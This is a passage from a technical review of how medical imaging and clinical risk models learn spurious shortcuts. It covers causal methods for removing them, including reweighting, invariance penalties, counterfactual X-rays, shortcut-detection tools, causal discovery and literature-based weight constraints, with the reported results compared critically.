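| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty within each diagnosis, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Standard training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| REx (equal errors across groups) | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The full method did best in the test without the correlation, but it doesn't seem to have removed the shortcut completely. If pneumonia looks the same in both sexes, a network that ignored sex would have the same AUC in both tests, but this network's AUC fell by 0.10.

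The network given standard training was also easy to beat, because it had evidently learned badly even with a strong shortcut available. About 75% of the training patients with pneumonia were women, compared with 4% of the others, so sex alone would give an AUC of 0.86 on data with the same correlation. Standard training reached only 0.71 on such data.

### Counterfactual invariance and its cost

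The penalty within each diagnosis follows from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* by Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021). They call a model counterfactually invariant to a variable V if changing V would not change its prediction for any patient. For example, a patient would get the same predicted risk whichever scanner took the X-ray.

Nobody has both versions of every image, but Veitch and colleagues proved that this property implies a pattern in ordinary data, which differs with the causal graph. If the disease causes the image's appearance, predictions must be independent of V among patients with the same diagnosis. In other datasets the image determines the label, as when the label is a radiologist's verdict on the image. If a confounder also links that label to V, predictions must be independent of V across all patients. Enforcing the wrong pattern can make the model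 worse, and Kaur and colleagues later proved that no single requirement suits every graph.

In Makar and colleagues' graph, the weights make the disease and the nuisance label independent, so a model that uses only X* satisfies both requirements in the weighted data. They suspect the version that compares images within each diagnosis did worse because a network trains on small batches, and splitting each batch by diagnosis leaves too few images to compare.

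Invariance can also discard information that would help at every hospital. Suppose breast tissue hides part of the lower lung, so that a certain shadow is visible in 80% of men with pneumonia, 40% of women with pneumonia, and 10% of patients of either sex without it. These rates are the same everywhere, and the shadow alone would give an AUC of 0.85 among men and 0.65 among women. A counterfactually invariant model can't use the shadow, because some patients would show it if they were men but not if they were women. If the model had no other sign to use, its AUC would be 0.5 for both sexes. Makar and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every image reveals X* in full.

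### Choosing among many candidate labels

Hospital records contain many possible nuisance labels, and balancing all of them at once would be impractical. Twelve yes-or-no labels and a diagnosis make 8,192 combinations, most of which would have few images or none. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, select the labels that matter with two tests:

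1. Given all the other labels, does this one still tell anything about the diagnosis? If not, it can't be a shortcut.
2. Given the diagnosis and all the other labels, does the image still tell anything about this one? If not, the network has no way to detect it.

Their example is diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, which doctors diagnose from photographs of the eye. Camera quality could pass both tests. High sugar intake raises the risk of the disease but probably doesn't otherwise alter the photograph, so it would fail the second test and the developer could ignore it.

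Statistical tests of independence work poorly on data with as many dimensions as an image. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network on half of the data to predict all the labels from the image, then run the second test on the other half, using the network's predictions in place of the pixels. They also extend the weights and the penalty to labels with any number of values.

In a test with bird photographs, 2 of 12 labels were real shortcuts, and the procedure found exactly those two in all 10 runs. With raw pixels it succeeded in one run. The medical test was weaker because it included only one candidate label. The researchers added black patches to 90% of the photographs of healthy eyes and 10% of those with retinopathy, then measured the AUC on data with the same correlation, none, or the reverse:

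| Training method | Same | None | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Weights only | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Under the reversed correlation, Zheng and Makar's approach improves on the others by 0.03, with a standard error of 0.026, although they write that it "vastly outperforms" them. The fall from 0.91 to 0.72 shows that the network still relied heavily on the patches.

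### A benchmark of removal methods

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, ran a broader comparison in February 2026. Feature disentanglement means separating what a network has learned about the disease from what it has learned about the shortcut. In most of the methods, the network reduces each image to four numbers. Two of them must predict the disease and the other two the shortcut, and a penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the pairs. The benchmark covered these methods:

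- **Distance correlation** measures dependence by checking whether images that lie far apart on one pair of numbers also lie far apart on the other.
- **Mutual information** measures how much one pair reveals about the other. A second network has to estimate it during training.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy** compares the distributions of the two pairs.
- **Adversarial training** uses a single representation. One classifier tries to read the shortcut from it, and the main network learns to make that impossible.
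- **Rebalancing** repeats images from rare groups, which does the same job as Makar and colleagues' weights.

Müller and Berens tried rebalancing alone and in combination with each of the other methods, and compared everything with standard training. They used three datasets. In the first, networks sorted handwritten digits into low and high, with thin or thick strokes as the shortcut. In the second, they detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in CheXpert X-rays, with sex as the shortcut. In the third, they detected drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional eye scans. The shortcut there was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise. The original training sets contained about 40,000 digits, 100,000 X-rays and 60,000 eye scans.

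They selected training images from each dataset so that disease and shortcut matched in 95% of cases. One test set had no correlation between the two, and another had the reverse correlation, so that 95% of its images had combinations that were rare in training. The fifth column below shows how often a simple classifier could correctly predict a patient's sex from the two numbers reserved for the disease. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

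| Method | X-rays, no correlation (AUC) | X-rays, reversed (AUC) | Eye scans, reversed (AUC) | Sex still readable | Minutes to train on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
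| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 |
| Mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |
| Mean discrepancy + rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 |

On the digits with the correlation reversed, standard training had an AUC of 0.88 and the best methods reached 0.98. On eye scans without a filter, every method scored 0.98 or 0.99.

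Müller and Berens recommend distance correlation with rebalancing, which performed well on all three datasets and trained quickly. Mutual information did about as well but took much longer to train. It took 76 minutes on the eye scans, compared with 5 for standard training, and more than eight hours on the digits, compared with one minute. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone came within 0.01 of the best result, so the more elaborate methods added almost nothing. They helped more on the eye scans, although the results for rebalancing varied considerably between training runs.

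Makar and colleagues' penalty uses mean discrepancy differently, so the poor results for that measure don't count against it. They compare the representation between patients with V = 0 and V = 1, whereas Müller and Berens compare the disease numbers with the shortcut numbers. If those two pairs of numbers were identical, they would pass Müller and Berens' test even though each pair would completely reveal the other.

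The planted correlation was strong, at 95%, and removing the shortcut helped less when the correlation was weaker. On the digits, no method did much better than standard training until the match between label and shortcut exceeded 85%. On the eye scans, gains appeared at around 90%, but on the X-rays several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Müller and Berens defend the 95% level by pointing to similarly strong correlations in the COVID-19 datasets. Their test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the results show resistance to one planted shortcut but don't measure performance at a new hospital.

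### Training on edited X-rays

Developers can also use image generators to break a correlation. They can edit an X-ray to show the same chest with a different scanner setting or an added disease, then train on both versions. Unlike reweighting, these edited versions, called counterfactual images, can provide examples of a group that has none in the real data.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) examines a shortcut based on the direction of the X-ray beam, which usually passes from back to front through patients who can stand and from front to back through those lying down. The researchers trained ten networks to detect pleural effusion, using data with an increasingly strong correlation between effusion and beam direction, then edited the direction in the test images. The edit changed 11% of predictions when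 the training data had no correlation and 47% when the correlation was strongest. On real images with the same correlation as the training data, the AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the networks' reliance on beam direction.

When Xing and colleagues compared remedies under the strongest correlation, training on edited images kept the share of changed predictions at 11.5%, compared with 59.3% for an untreated network. Repeating images from rare groups was less effective. But the study used the same kind of edited image to train and test the networks. The edits may also have altered more than the beam direction. In a separate check of the generator, a classifier recovered the original effusion status from only 73% of images after such an edit, though the classifier itself may have caused some of those errors.

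*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that look for many findings at once, and it reports results from external hospitals. Very ill patients tend to have several findings, so a network can treat one as a sign of another. The paper's editing tool adds a finding the user names to a normal X-ray. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, and for six of the findings the requested change was present in 89% to 99% of cases. However, the edits often added an enlarged heart that the user had not requested.

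The team trained a network on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares this network with an existing one trained only on real NIH images, and with Ark+, a foundation model trained on six datasets. None of the three had trained on the X-rays from Alicante, Spain. Ark+ had trained on images from Stanford, so the last two columns leave it out.

| Finding | Alicante: real only | Alicante: with synthetic | Alicante: Ark+ | Stanford: real only | Stanford: with synthetic |
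|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Lung mass | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Synthetic images improved ten of the eleven results, mostly by 0.01 to 0.05. Removing a shortcut may not fully explain the improvement, because the generator was trained on a large Boston collection and its images therefore also added information from a second hospital.

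Ark+ did better in Alicante on every finding except hernia, even though it had a shortcut of its own. When Cooke and colleagues added a lung mass to normal X-rays, Ark+'s predictions for all the other findings rose by 20 to 58 percentile points. Its better results in Alicante favour the view that more data matter more than removing shortcuts, although Ark+ also used a different design and sharper images. The edited training images also introduced a new problem, because each was meant to show a single added finding and the network learned to treat one finding as evidence against the others.

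### When removal does harm

Removing a patient characteristic from a model is a mistake if that characteristic affects the disease. Makar and colleagues' graph has no arrow from V to Y, but for many diseases there should be an arrow from age or sex. Suppose osteoporosis affects 20% of older women and 5% of older men at every hospital, and an X-ray finding multiplies the odds of the disease by four in both sexes. A patient with the finding has a 50% risk if she is a woman and a 17% risk if he is a man. With equal numbers of women and men, the weights would create a population in which both sexes have a 12.5% rate, and the model would predict a 36% risk for any patient with the finding. At every hospital, that prediction would be too low for women and too high for men.

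Jones, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *A causal perspective on dataset bias in machine learning for medical imaging*, distinguish three ways in which a dataset can differ between groups of patients:

- In a **prevalence disparity**, the disease is more common in one group. If the difference comes only from how someone collected the data, weights can correct it. If it is real, as with osteoporosis, the model needs it.
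- In a **presentation disparity**, the disease looks different in the two groups, like the shadow that breast tissue hides. A model that must treat both groups alike loses signs that are useful in one of them.
- In an **annotation disparity**, doctors label the same condition differently, for example by missing it more often in women. Invariance can't recover the missed diagnoses, and someone has to correct the labels.

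Jones and colleagues warn that these three situations can look the same in the data but require different remedies. For example, any of the three could cause a network to detect fewer cases in women. They argue that most existing methods for reducing bias suit only a narrow set of these situations.

Even an appropriate correction may not hold when the model is used at a new site. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied X-rays from six collections and images of skin and eyes. They confirmed that networks use demographic shortcuts when classifying disease. Correcting for these shortcuts reduced the differences in error between groups on data from the training source, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest at new sites. The models that performed most evenly at new sites tended to be those whose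 representations encoded the least demographic information.

Developers who must choose a model before seeing a new hospital's data could therefore check how much demographic information each model's representation contains, as well as how fair the model is at the original hospital. The finding concerns differences between groups, so it doesn't show that removing demographic information raises average performance at new hospitals.

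### Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

All of these methods require someone to suspect the shortcut first, and Makar and colleagues list this as a limitation. Zheng and Makar's tests narrow down a list of candidate shortcuts, but someone has to supply the list. Several groups have built tools that search a dataset for candidates before anyone trains a diagnostic model.

In the summer of 2026, the Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* described one of these, G-AUDIT, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. Mathias Unberath, one of its developers, gave the example of a cancer clinic whose skin photographs often include a ruler because doctors there track tumour growth. A network might learn to associate rulers with cancer, then fail on photographs that patients take with their phones.

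*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that calculates two scores for every attribute in the records, such as the patient's age or the year of the image. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis, and detectability measures how well a network can infer the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, because a network would have to detect the attribute in the image and use it to improve its predictions.

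A network might detect an attribute by inferring it from signs of the disease. If cancer patients are older, for instance, the network could use signs of cancer to predict age. The tool therefore trains a separate network for each diagnosis when the disease causes the image's appearance. It doesn't do this when the image determines the label, because the label is then a collider and separating patients by it would create false associations.

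Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignancy as the outcome:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original height of the image | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original width of the image | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
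| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three highest-risk attributes describe the image, not the patient. The team had resized every image to the same dimensions, but a network could still predict the original size. They suggest that original size is a proxy for the camera or clinic. A search limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed this.

To estimate the possible damage, the researchers planted an artificial mark with the same utility in the images, trained a network, and reversed the mark's relation to the diagnosis in the test data. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to the worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and a complete reversal is unlikely in practice.

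G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In doctors' notes, the medical specialty was a more likely shortcut than race or sex for two of three tasks of recognising stigmatising language. In intensive-care records, it showed that networks could easily detect missing measurements and the use of vasopressors. G-AUDIT can't distinguish a sound predictor from a shortcut, so deciding whether that is a problem takes medical judgement. It can also examine only recorded attributes. If the records didn't mention rulers, it could find them only through a related attribute, such as the clinic.

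An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), screened only images and reliably identified planted marks that were almost invisible. *SHORTKIT-ML* uses 12 detection methods to look for shortcuts in the representations of trained networks. On simulated data with no shortcut, three of the methods raised false alarms, but seven or more never flagged a shortcut together. Requiring seven methods to agree therefore avoids false alarms but misses weak shortcuts, which only five methods detected.

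Searching a model's representations can also flag information that the model barely uses. In Müller and Berens's benchmark, a classifier could still identify sex from the rebalanced network's disease numbers 67% of the time, yet the network did almost as well as the best method when the correlation reversed. Removing one confirmed shortcut doesn't guarantee a sound model, because the network may switch to another cue, and the COVID-19 datasets contained several.

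## Where causal knowledge comes from, and whether it explains the gains

Every causal method needs a source for its claims about what causes what. Developers can run an algorithm on patient data, ask experts, or take effect sizes from earlier studies. In *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used published effect sizes to limit the weights of models trained at single hospitals, and the models did much better at other hospitals. Most of that gain seems to come from making up for a shortage of data, and it is unclear whether it matters that the published effects are causal.

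### How an algorithm infers arrows

A causal graph implies that some variables will be statistically independent, so causal discovery algorithms work backwards from the independences they find in the data. In the first section's pneumonia graph, calcium in the aorta and pneumonia correlate across all patients but not among patients of the same age, which suggests that no arrow joins them directly. The PC algorithm, a classic method of this kind, applies the idea to every pair of variables:

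1. It starts with a line between every two variables.
2. It tests whether each pair is independent, first across all patients, then among patients who share the same value of one other variable, then of two others, and so on. It deletes the line if any test finds independence.
3. It looks for colliders. Pneumonia and appendicitis are independent in the general population but become associated among inpatients, so both arrows must point into hospital admission.
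4. It adds any further arrowheads that it needs to avoid loops or colliders that the tests have ruled out.

Some lines in the graph never get a direction. For example, calcium ← age → pneumonia, calcium → age → pneumonia and pneumonia → age → calcium all imply that calcium and pneumonia are independent among patients of the same age. More data can't distinguish these three graphs, but a person can rule out the last two because neither calcium nor pneumonia changes anyone's age.

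The PC algorithm also assumes that the data include every common cause. A related algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), drops this assumption and produces a partial ancestral graph. In this graph, a double-headed arrow stands for a hidden common cause, and a circle at the end of a line means that the data can't determine whether an arrowhead belongs there.

Both algorithms depend on tests that often fail in small clinical datasets. If a test misses a real association, the algorithm deletes a real link. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) tried three tests designed for data with missing values. On samples of 250 records from benchmark networks with known graphs, the tests detected at most 30% of the real associations, even when no values were missing. Missing values make this worse, because many tests can use only patients with a value for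 every variable in the test. If each value is missing 30% of the time, a test of two variables that conditions on three others can use only about 250 × 0.7⁵ = 42 patients.

### Six possible graphs for retinoblastoma

In *Causality-Guided Machine Learning for Retinoblastoma Survival Prediction*, Chen and Ishida (2026) ran the PC algorithm on American registry data for 1,015 patients with retinoblastoma, a rare eye cancer of early childhood. They gave it six features that each predicted survival individually, and whether the patient had died within five years.

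Two lines in the resulting graph had no direction. One joined the stage of the cancer to surgery beyond the original tumour site, and Chen and Ishida considered an arrow in either direction or no link. The other joined survival to a record of whether this was the patient's first cancer. Since a death can't change an earlier record, they considered only an arrow towards survival or no link. Three options for the first pair and two for the second made six graphs. An undirected line strictly means that a link exists and only its direction is unknown, so two graphs would have been enough.

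Chen and Ishida dropped the first-cancer entry under all six graphs. It was irrelevant in graphs where it had no link to survival. Where it was a direct cause, they regarded it as a summary of the other features and thought it would make the model harder to interpret. But the min-max theorem requires a model to include every direct cause, so they based this decision on their own judgement rather than the graph. They kept surgery beyond the tumour site, which they interpret as a marker of severe disease. Whether a patient has this surgery also depends on doctors' decisions, and Saria's group would ask whether those decisions vary between hospitals.

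The causal step made no difference to the final model. Chen and Ishida separately ran LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, on all the candidate features. LASSO selected nine, and they kept the four that had also passed the causal screening. LASSO did not select the first-cancer entry, so the same four features would have remained without any graph.

On the test patients, a standard survival model with these four features had a concordance index (the equivalent of an AUC for survival times) of 0.687, compared with 0.652 for the model with the nine features LASSO selected. Only 12 of the 102 test patients died, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A random survival forest reached 0.739, but Chen and Ishida used the same test patients to choose it as the best model. They describe better transfer to other populations as a hypothesis that still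 needs external validation.

### Merging graphs from incomplete cohorts

Li and colleagues combined two small cohorts of people with spinal cord injuries from the Swiss Paraplegic Center to try to learn more from the data. One contained 250 patients and focused on pressure injuries (wounds from prolonged pressure on the skin) that develop in hospital. The other covered 266 episodes of surgery for pressure injuries in 174 patients. The cohorts had only eight usable predictors of length of stay in common.

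The method first fills gaps in the records with typical values and runs FCI on the shared variables from both cohorts. It then builds a larger graph for each cohort and adds the links from the shared graph. Next, it re-estimates each variable's missing values from its Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about it, and repeats the process. On simulated data, merging raised the F1 score of the recovered links from about 0.63 to 0.71.

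In the pooled patient data, arrows ran from age, haemoglobin and albumin (a blood protein) to length of stay. Analysed separately, one cohort had shown the arrows from age and haemoglobin, and the other had shown the arrow from albumin. The directions came from a rule that a measurement at admission can't result from a stay that ends later. The arrow from albumin is less certain than the other two. When the team recorded age the same way in both cohorts and repeatedly resampled the patients, the link from albumin appeared in only a minority of the samples.

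These three features predicted length of stay poorly by themselves, explaining 52% of its variation (R²) in one cohort and 21% in the other. The Markov blankets from the full graphs did much better. The table compares these blankets with all available features and gives the number of features in brackets where Li and colleagues report it.

| Outcome | Measure | Features from the graph | All features |
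|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay, first cohort | R² | 0.745 (21) | 0.761 (43) |
| Length of stay, surgical cohort | R² | 0.746 (34) | 0.779 (87) |
| Secondary pressure-injury complication | AUC | 0.776 (50) | 0.752 (75) |
| Urinary tract infection | AUC | 0.894 (50) | 0.894 |

The features from the graph clearly outperformed the full set of features for only one outcome, and an ordinary statistical method of selecting features came close on that outcome, with an AUC of 0.771. For a fifth outcome, bone infection, the six features from the graph had an AUC of 0.848, against 0.87 to 0.90 for ordinary selection methods. The graph therefore gave shorter lists of predictors with little loss of accuracy, but the team didn't test whether those lists transfer better to another hospital. Testing on new patients also matters within a cohort like this one, where some people had several operations.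 When Li and colleagues kept all of each patient's episodes together in either the training or the test data, the AUC for urinary tract infection fell from 0.894 to 0.778.

They also found a shortcut that their graph had not removed. A model that predicted whether patients in the first cohort had a pressure injury reached an AUC of about 0.95, even without the injury's recorded stage, which defines the outcome. Individually, the clinical predictors had AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.81. The researchers traced the high score to missing data, because staff had recorded different measurements for patients with and without an injury. They rejected the result because the model was detecting how a patient's data had been collected. Checking whether each feature is a plausible cause would not have exposed this shortcut, because it lay in which values were missing.

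### A penalty instead of a strict selection

Since algorithms make mistakes, a developer may not want to delete every feature that an algorithm classifies as non-causal. Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, discourage the model from using such features but don't forbid it. They describe their penalty as the gap between a feature's statistical contribution to the prediction and its estimated causal contribution. For a model f, training minimises

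average prediction error + λ · average over patients of Σⱼ |xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ| · (1 − Aⱼ).

The derivative measures how quickly the prediction changes with feature j, and multiplying it by the feature's value estimates how much the feature contributes for that patient. Aⱼ is 1 if FCI finds that the feature may be a cause of the outcome or shares a hidden cause with it, and 0 otherwise. The estimated causal contribution is therefore only a yes or no. The penalty applies only to features with Aⱼ = 0, and the developer sets its strength with λ.

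Bhasker and colleagues did not test the method at an outside hospital. Their nearest equivalent was a simulation with two causes, a symptom of the disease, a column of noise, and a shortcut that predicted the disease in the training data but not in the test data. An ordinary neural network had an F1 score of 0.99 on the training data and 0.81 on the test data. With the penalty, the scores were 0.89 and 0.81. The penalised network relied less on the shortcut, but it predicted no better on the test data.

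The penalty also reduced reliance on the symptom, although the symptom was related to the disease in the same way in both settings. The symptom averaged 2 in patients with the disease and −2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1, so diagnosing the disease whenever the symptom was above zero would have been right for about 98% of patients in either setting. The simulation thus illustrates the advantage of using Saria's stable predictors, which may include effects of the disease, over preferring causes.

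In a second test, the team used 100 records from ALARM, a simulated patient-monitoring system with a known causal graph, to predict high blood pressure. With the penalty at λ = 1, the network gave most weight to the two true causes, but its F1 score was 0.56. A weaker penalty (λ = 0.01) raised the score to 0.67, and a network with ordinary regularisation scored 0.70. On 500 real patients, the method predicted death in hospital about as well as its competitors, but the training and test patients came from the same dataset.

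### What experts add

The most useful causal knowledge in the retinoblastoma and spinal injury studies was the order of events, which came from people, not the algorithms. Experts also know about mechanisms that a dataset is too small or too confounded to reveal. In Nastl and Hardt's experiments, the features that algorithms selected always did worse than the wider set the researchers had chosen from the literature.

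Lai and colleagues found several associations that were the opposite of what experts would expect. In the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), which followed 6,814 American adults, people who drank more alcohol had slightly lower blood pressure. The standardised slope shrank from −0.088 to −0.021 after the team adjusted for demographics and medication, so confounding explained most of the association. An algorithm without those variables could have inferred a protective effect.

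Experts can be wrong too. In the same data, people with diabetes had better kidney filtration, and adjustment hardly changed this. Diabetes damages the kidneys in the long run but can raise the filtration rate in its early stages, so the expectation that it lowers filtration may have been too simple. Experts also tend to know the direction of an effect better than its size, and a prediction model needs both.

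### Published effect sizes as limits on a model

Lai and colleagues' method, which they call the Causal Envelope, takes directions and sizes from the medical literature before anyone looks at the outcomes. The model is an ordinary weighted sum, in which p is the patient's risk, each Z is a feature in units of its standard deviation, and the c's are the weights:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = c₀ + c₁Z₁ + c₂Z₂ + …

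A published study may fix a weight at one value, restrict it to a range, or determine only its sign. The local data always set the baseline risk c₀ and the weights of features without usable evidence, such as some new CT measurements. The researchers also removed events after the scan and composite measures that duplicate other features, such as body mass index when the model already includes height and weight.

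For example, suppose published studies report that each 10-point rise in blood pressure increases the risk of death by 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 30%. If the standard deviation among the local patients is 20 points, the weight must lie between 2 × ln 1.1 = 0.19 and 2 × ln 1.3 = 0.52. If chance or confounding made high blood pressure appear protective in the local data, the fitted weight would normally be 0.19, or zero if only the sign were fixed. The sign constraint set the weight to zero in 89% of the fits for the width of the pulmonary artery, which lung disease enlarges. Without the constraint, a wider artery would have lowered the predicted cardiovascular risk.

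The main test used the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), which enrolled heavy smokers aged 55 to 74 at 33 American hospitals. Lai and colleagues trained a separate model of cardiovascular death at each hospital and tested it at the other 32. These single-hospital models had very little freedom, because the team fixed nine of the 13 weights at published values and confined the other four to published ranges. The results were as follows:

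- The mean AUC at the other hospitals was 0.725, compared with 0.656 for the same kind of model without constraints.
- The calibration slope was between 0.80 and 1.25, which the team considered acceptable, for 28 of the 33 models. Only 8 of the unconstrained models met this standard.
- The constrained models beat eight ordinary survival and machine-learning methods in all 264 comparisons, although those methods had to fit 23 to 34 columns of data each.

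In MESA, where the model had 22 predictors, the constraints raised the AUC for cardiovascular death within ten years from 0.789 to 0.807. This improvement is uncertain because only 49 of the test participants died of cardiovascular disease in that time. The American Heart Association's existing risk calculator, PREVENT, had an AUC of 0.817 with its published coefficients.

Lai and colleagues also checked the MESA model against trials of cholesterol-lowering treatment. They reduced each participant's LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L in the model and left the other measurements unchanged. The predicted risk of cardiovascular death fell to 0.865 times its original level. In a combined analysis of 26 randomised trials with 170,000 participants, the corresponding ratio for vascular deaths was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.90). Of 24 machine-learning configurations without constraints, 20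 wrongly predicted a higher risk for 46% to 100% of participants. Low cholesterol can look dangerous in such data because doctors prescribe statins to people at high risk, and because serious illness can also lower cholesterol.

The close match is good evidence for the published figures but weaker evidence for the method. The team took the weights of core risk factors from established risk equations, so MESA's outcomes had little influence on the result. A similar check on blood pressure was less precise. Lowering it by 10 points gave a ratio of 0.876, compared with trial ratios of 0.87 for deaths from any cause and 0.80 for major cardiovascular events.

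### How much of the gain is help with small samples

The NLST training data contained 1,789 cardiovascular deaths, or about 54 per hospital. A model that estimates 12 weights from 54 deaths will get many of the weights badly wrong, so almost any reliable outside information will help. If this explains the gain, the gain should disappear as more hospitals contribute data.

Lai and colleagues ran this test. The middle AUC column in the table is for models in which the team removed the constraints on the four weights that had published ranges and kept the other constraints. The last two columns show how far the calibration slope typically is from its ideal value of 1, so smaller is better.

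| Hospitals in training | AUC, all constraints | AUC, four weights freed | Slope error, all constraints | Slope error, no constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.698 | 0.178 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.713 | 0.173 | 0.183 |
| 4 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.160 | 0.072 |
| 8 | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.166 | 0.035 |
| 32 | 0.726 | 0.725 | 0.153 | 0.017 |

With 32 training hospitals, the advantage in AUC disappeared. Four ordinary methods trained on the same hospitals, including neural networks and boosted trees, had AUCs between 0.726 and 0.728. The unconstrained model was also better calibrated than the constrained one with four or more hospitals. The team offers a version that relaxes the constraints as data accumulate, which avoids this loss of calibration.

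Moving a model to a different population is a harder test. Lai and colleagues trained models on all the NLST training data and applied them to MESA, whose participants were not selected for heavy smoking and came from four racial and ethnic groups. After correcting only the baseline risk, they found that the constrained model and an unconstrained logistic regression both had an AUC of 0.803, and that the regression was slightly better calibrated. If the constraints protected against unstable relations in a way that more data could not, they should have helped with this change of population.

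The main benefit of the constraints is therefore practical, because a hospital needs fewer patients to develop the model. By a standard sample-size formula, it would need 1,110 patients for the constrained model and 6,043 for the unconstrained one. Twelve of the 33 hospitals had enough patients for the constrained model, and none had enough for the unconstrained one. Most of the reduction comes from estimating four weights instead of twelve, which alone cuts the requirement by a factor of three.

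### Shrinkage, direction and size

A comparison with ridge regression helps to explain why the constraints work in small samples. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, shrinks every weight towards zero without using any medical knowledge. In MESA it did worse than the constrained model, which suggests that it matters which values the weights shrink towards. But the only ridge variant with a reported AUC, 0.713, is an unusually weak comparison. It shrank the weights of the 13 predictors with published weights or ranges towards zero and freely fitted only eight others, so it left out much of what doctors know about heart disease.

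At single NLST hospitals, a model that used the published weights unchanged for every predictor had a mean AUC of 0.725, the same as the model that fitted four weights to local patients. The local data therefore added almost nothing to the ranking of patients. Fitting did help with the larger, full NLST data, where weights fitted within the constraints had an AUC of 0.723, compared with 0.717 for the fixed published weights, and were better calibrated.

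The constraints don't need to be strict, either. Lai and colleagues tried a standard statistical technique, using priors that pull each weight towards its published value without forbidding any value. The AUC stayed within 0.001 of the original method's, even though the weight for calcium in the aorta had the wrong sign in 68 to 115 of 200 fits, depending on the analysis. A wrong sign on one feature may therefore barely affect prediction.

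Constraining only the direction of each effect gave mixed results. In the full NLST data, sign-only constraints performed as well as the full method, but so did a model with no constraints. For predicting lung cancer from a single hospital's data, the median AUC was 0.657 with signs alone, 0.665 with published ranges as well, and 0.635 for the best ordinary method, so signs accounted for most of the improvement. Signs alone were not enough in MESA, because confounding pushed the weights of six established risk factors to zero in 63% to 85% of fits. Adding published ranges kept those factors in the model.

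To test how much the directions of the effects matter, the team reversed some of them in the single-hospital models. Reversing three of nine cut the AUC from 0.725 to about 0.60, and reversing all nine cut it to 0.29. Multiplying all the published effects by a common factor between 0.2 and 5 hardly changed the ranking. But multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order of patients unchanged, so this result doesn't show that the sizes are unimportant. A better test would change the sizes of the effects relative to each other.

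Ordinary methods also sometimes worked on small samples. Lai and colleagues drew samples of 250 MESA participants, with about six cardiovascular deaths per sample. The mean AUC was 0.555 without constraints and 0.717 with them, but a Cox model, the standard method for survival data, reached 0.753 without using published weights. At single NLST hospitals, however, Cox models averaged only 0.668.

### Whether the published figures are causal

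Many published hazard ratios come from observational studies, which compare people who happen to differ in some habit or condition. Lai and colleagues drew on sources including a national health survey for high blood pressure and a review of cohort studies for alcohol. Researchers have long disputed whether moderate drinking protects the heart or whether healthier people are more likely to drink moderately. The original weight for coronary calcium came from NLST itself, but replacing it with an estimate from an Italian trial changed the AUC by less than 0.001.

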